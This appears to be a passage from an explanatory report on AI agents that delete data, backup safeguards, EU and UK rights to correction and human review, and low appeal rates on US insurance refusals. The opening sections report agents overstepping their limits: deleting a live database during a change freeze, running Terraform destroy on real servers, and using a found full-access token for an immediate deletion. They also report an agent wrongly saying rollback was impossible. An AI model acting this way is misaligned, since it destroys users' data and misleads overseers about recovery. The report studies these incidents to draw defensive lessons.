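In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database despite a freeze on all changes (Fortune, 2025). The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones and improving its rollback system.

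Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) describes a cleanup that went wrong while he was using the agent Claude Code to move a website in February 2026. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud equipment according to a file listing what exists. The file was still on his old computer, so Terraform created duplicates of equipment he already had. Grigorev asked the agent to remove only the duplicates. While it was working, he gave it an archive containing the old file. The agent replaced the current file with the old one and then told Terraform to destroy everything on the list, which now included his real servers.

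The command deleted a database with two and a half years of coursework from Grigorev's online school, along with its automatic backups. One table held 1,943,200 rows. To get faster help, Grigorev bought a support plan that added about 10% to his cloud bill. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, found a copy that he couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Fortune (2026) also reported the deletion and the recovery.

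Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent and for never fully testing his backups. He now runs destructive commands himself and keeps extra backups outside Terraform's control. Every night, software builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it. This is a better safeguard than checking that a backup file exists, because it tests whether the backup can produce a working database.

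In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, said that a single request had deleted both the database and the backups stored with it, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

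The company's cloud host, Railway, published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In it, Abdelwahab writes that the agent was working on something unrelated when it found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's machine. The token gave access to the entire account, although Railway also offered tokens with narrower access. A person deleting the database through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the agent used a different route that deleted the database immediately. Railway recovered all the data and extended the 48-hour window to that route.

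Two later cases differed in whether a copy of the lost files survived. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported in November 2026 that Claude had deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes, but Dropbox still had the files. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a finished season of a Swedish television production that disappeared from a server whose backup system had failed, so the editors had to start again from the raw footage. Unnamed sources blamed an AI agent, but the broadcaster's investigation blamed "the human factor".

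In the Grigorev and PocketOS cases, the usual backups disappeared, or seemed to disappear, along with the data, so the shop should keep a copy that the agent doesn't have permission to access. It also shouldn't ask the agent whether recovery is possible, since Replit's agent got that wrong.

We can't estimate from these stories how often agents delete data, because most accidents probably never reach the news. Newer models may cause fewer accidents. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. But the tests only compare two models, so the shop can't use them to estimate an accident rate.

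People also notice deletions more quickly than subtler errors. Grigorev noticed the same evening that his site was down. But if an agent changes a refund from £40 to £30, a 48-hour undo window may close before anyone looks. The strongest models in Laban and colleagues' editing test did most of their damage through such alterations, so the shop should keep old versions at least until the deadline for customer complaints has passed.

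### Rights to correction and human review

When a decision concerns a person, the law may require the shop to correct its records or review the decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats correction and review as separate rights.

The right to correction covers personal data, so a customer can ask the shop to correct a wrong delivery date for their order. The shop normally has one month to respond and can extend this by two months for complex requests. The customer can also ask the shop to restrict its use of the date while checking it. If the shop has passed the wrong date to other companies, it must tell them about the correction unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This comes close to the engineering rule that a reversal has to reach later steps, but correcting the date doesn't automatically rerun the decision that relied on it.

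Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A refusal of credit is a typical example. Refusing a £40 refund is a less clear case, although it could count as a legal effect if the shop owes the money under a contract. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can obtain human intervention, explain their side and contest the decision.

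The rule may still apply to an organisation that hands its output to someone else. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A re-reader's recommendation might also count if staff nearly always follow it.

The UK has moved away from the EU's general restriction on fully automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may usually let software make significant decisions alone, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive information such as health data. They must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. People in the UK also still have the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected.

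Both laws let a person challenge a decision, but neither guarantees that the reviewer will change it or that a change will repair the consequences. They also leave much of the work to the person affected. A customer has to realise that the verdict is wrong and then ask for a review. The shop could reduce this burden by telling customers which facts led to a refusal, so that they can spot a wrong date.

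### How few people appeal

Figures from US health insurance show how many refusals may go unchallenged. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within Medicare, the public programme that mainly covers older people. They pay for some treatments only with "prior authorization", meaning that the insurer has approved the treatment in advance.

The figures below cover prior authorization as a whole, without separating decisions that involved AI from those that didn't. They therefore describe how people respond to refusals and can't be used as an error rate for AI.

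Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total, according to the American Hospital Association's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the health research organisation KFF. That analysis, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, found that only 11.5% of the denials led to an appeal, up from 7.5% in 2019. Of those appeals, 80.7% succeeded at least partly.

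That is roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 full or partial reversals, with the reversals making up about 9% of all denials. The other 3.6 million denials stood without an appeal. Nobody can say how many of these were wrong, but the absence of an appeal isn't evidence that a denial was right. People may be more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the 80.7% reversal rate probably doesn't apply to the denials that weren't appealed. A reversal also doesn't prove that the insurer misjudged the original request, because a doctor may have added a missing document.

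A later brief, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, covers 2025 and two other kinds of insurance: Medicaid, which serves people with low incomes, and the Affordable Care Act (ACA) Marketplace, where individuals buy plans. The last column for the Marketplace covers only the federally run part.

| 2025 | Standard requests denied | Appealed denials overturned |
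|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| ACA Marketplace | 18% | 43% |

Appeals were again rare in 2025. The Medicare Advantage figures shouldn't be read as a trend from 2024, because the 12% covers only standard requests and insurers reported the data under new rules. The averages also hide large differences between insurers, with denial rates for standard Medicare Advantage requests ranging from 5% at Elevance to 17% at UnitedHealth Group (MedCity News, 2026).

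In 2025, Medicare Advantage insurers had up to 14 days to decide a standard request and 72 hours to decide an urgent one, according to KFF. A patient who wins an appeal may therefore have waited two weeks for the first decision before appealing. Approval then lets treatment go ahead, but it can't reverse any harm from the delay.

If the shop's customers appealed at the 2024 Medicare Advantage rate, only about five of the 40 people the re-reader newly and wrongly refused would ask for a review. If their appeals also succeeded at the Medicare Advantage rate, about four would win, leaving 36 without their money. More might appeal, since people with valid claims have more reason to object, but appeals would not correct the 14 new wrong payments.

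After a successful appeal, the shop can check whether the same fault affected other customers. If a customer proves that the re-reader misapplied the 30-day limit, for example, staff can search the change log for other refusals that relied on that limit, recheck them and pay any customers who were wrongly refused but never appealed.
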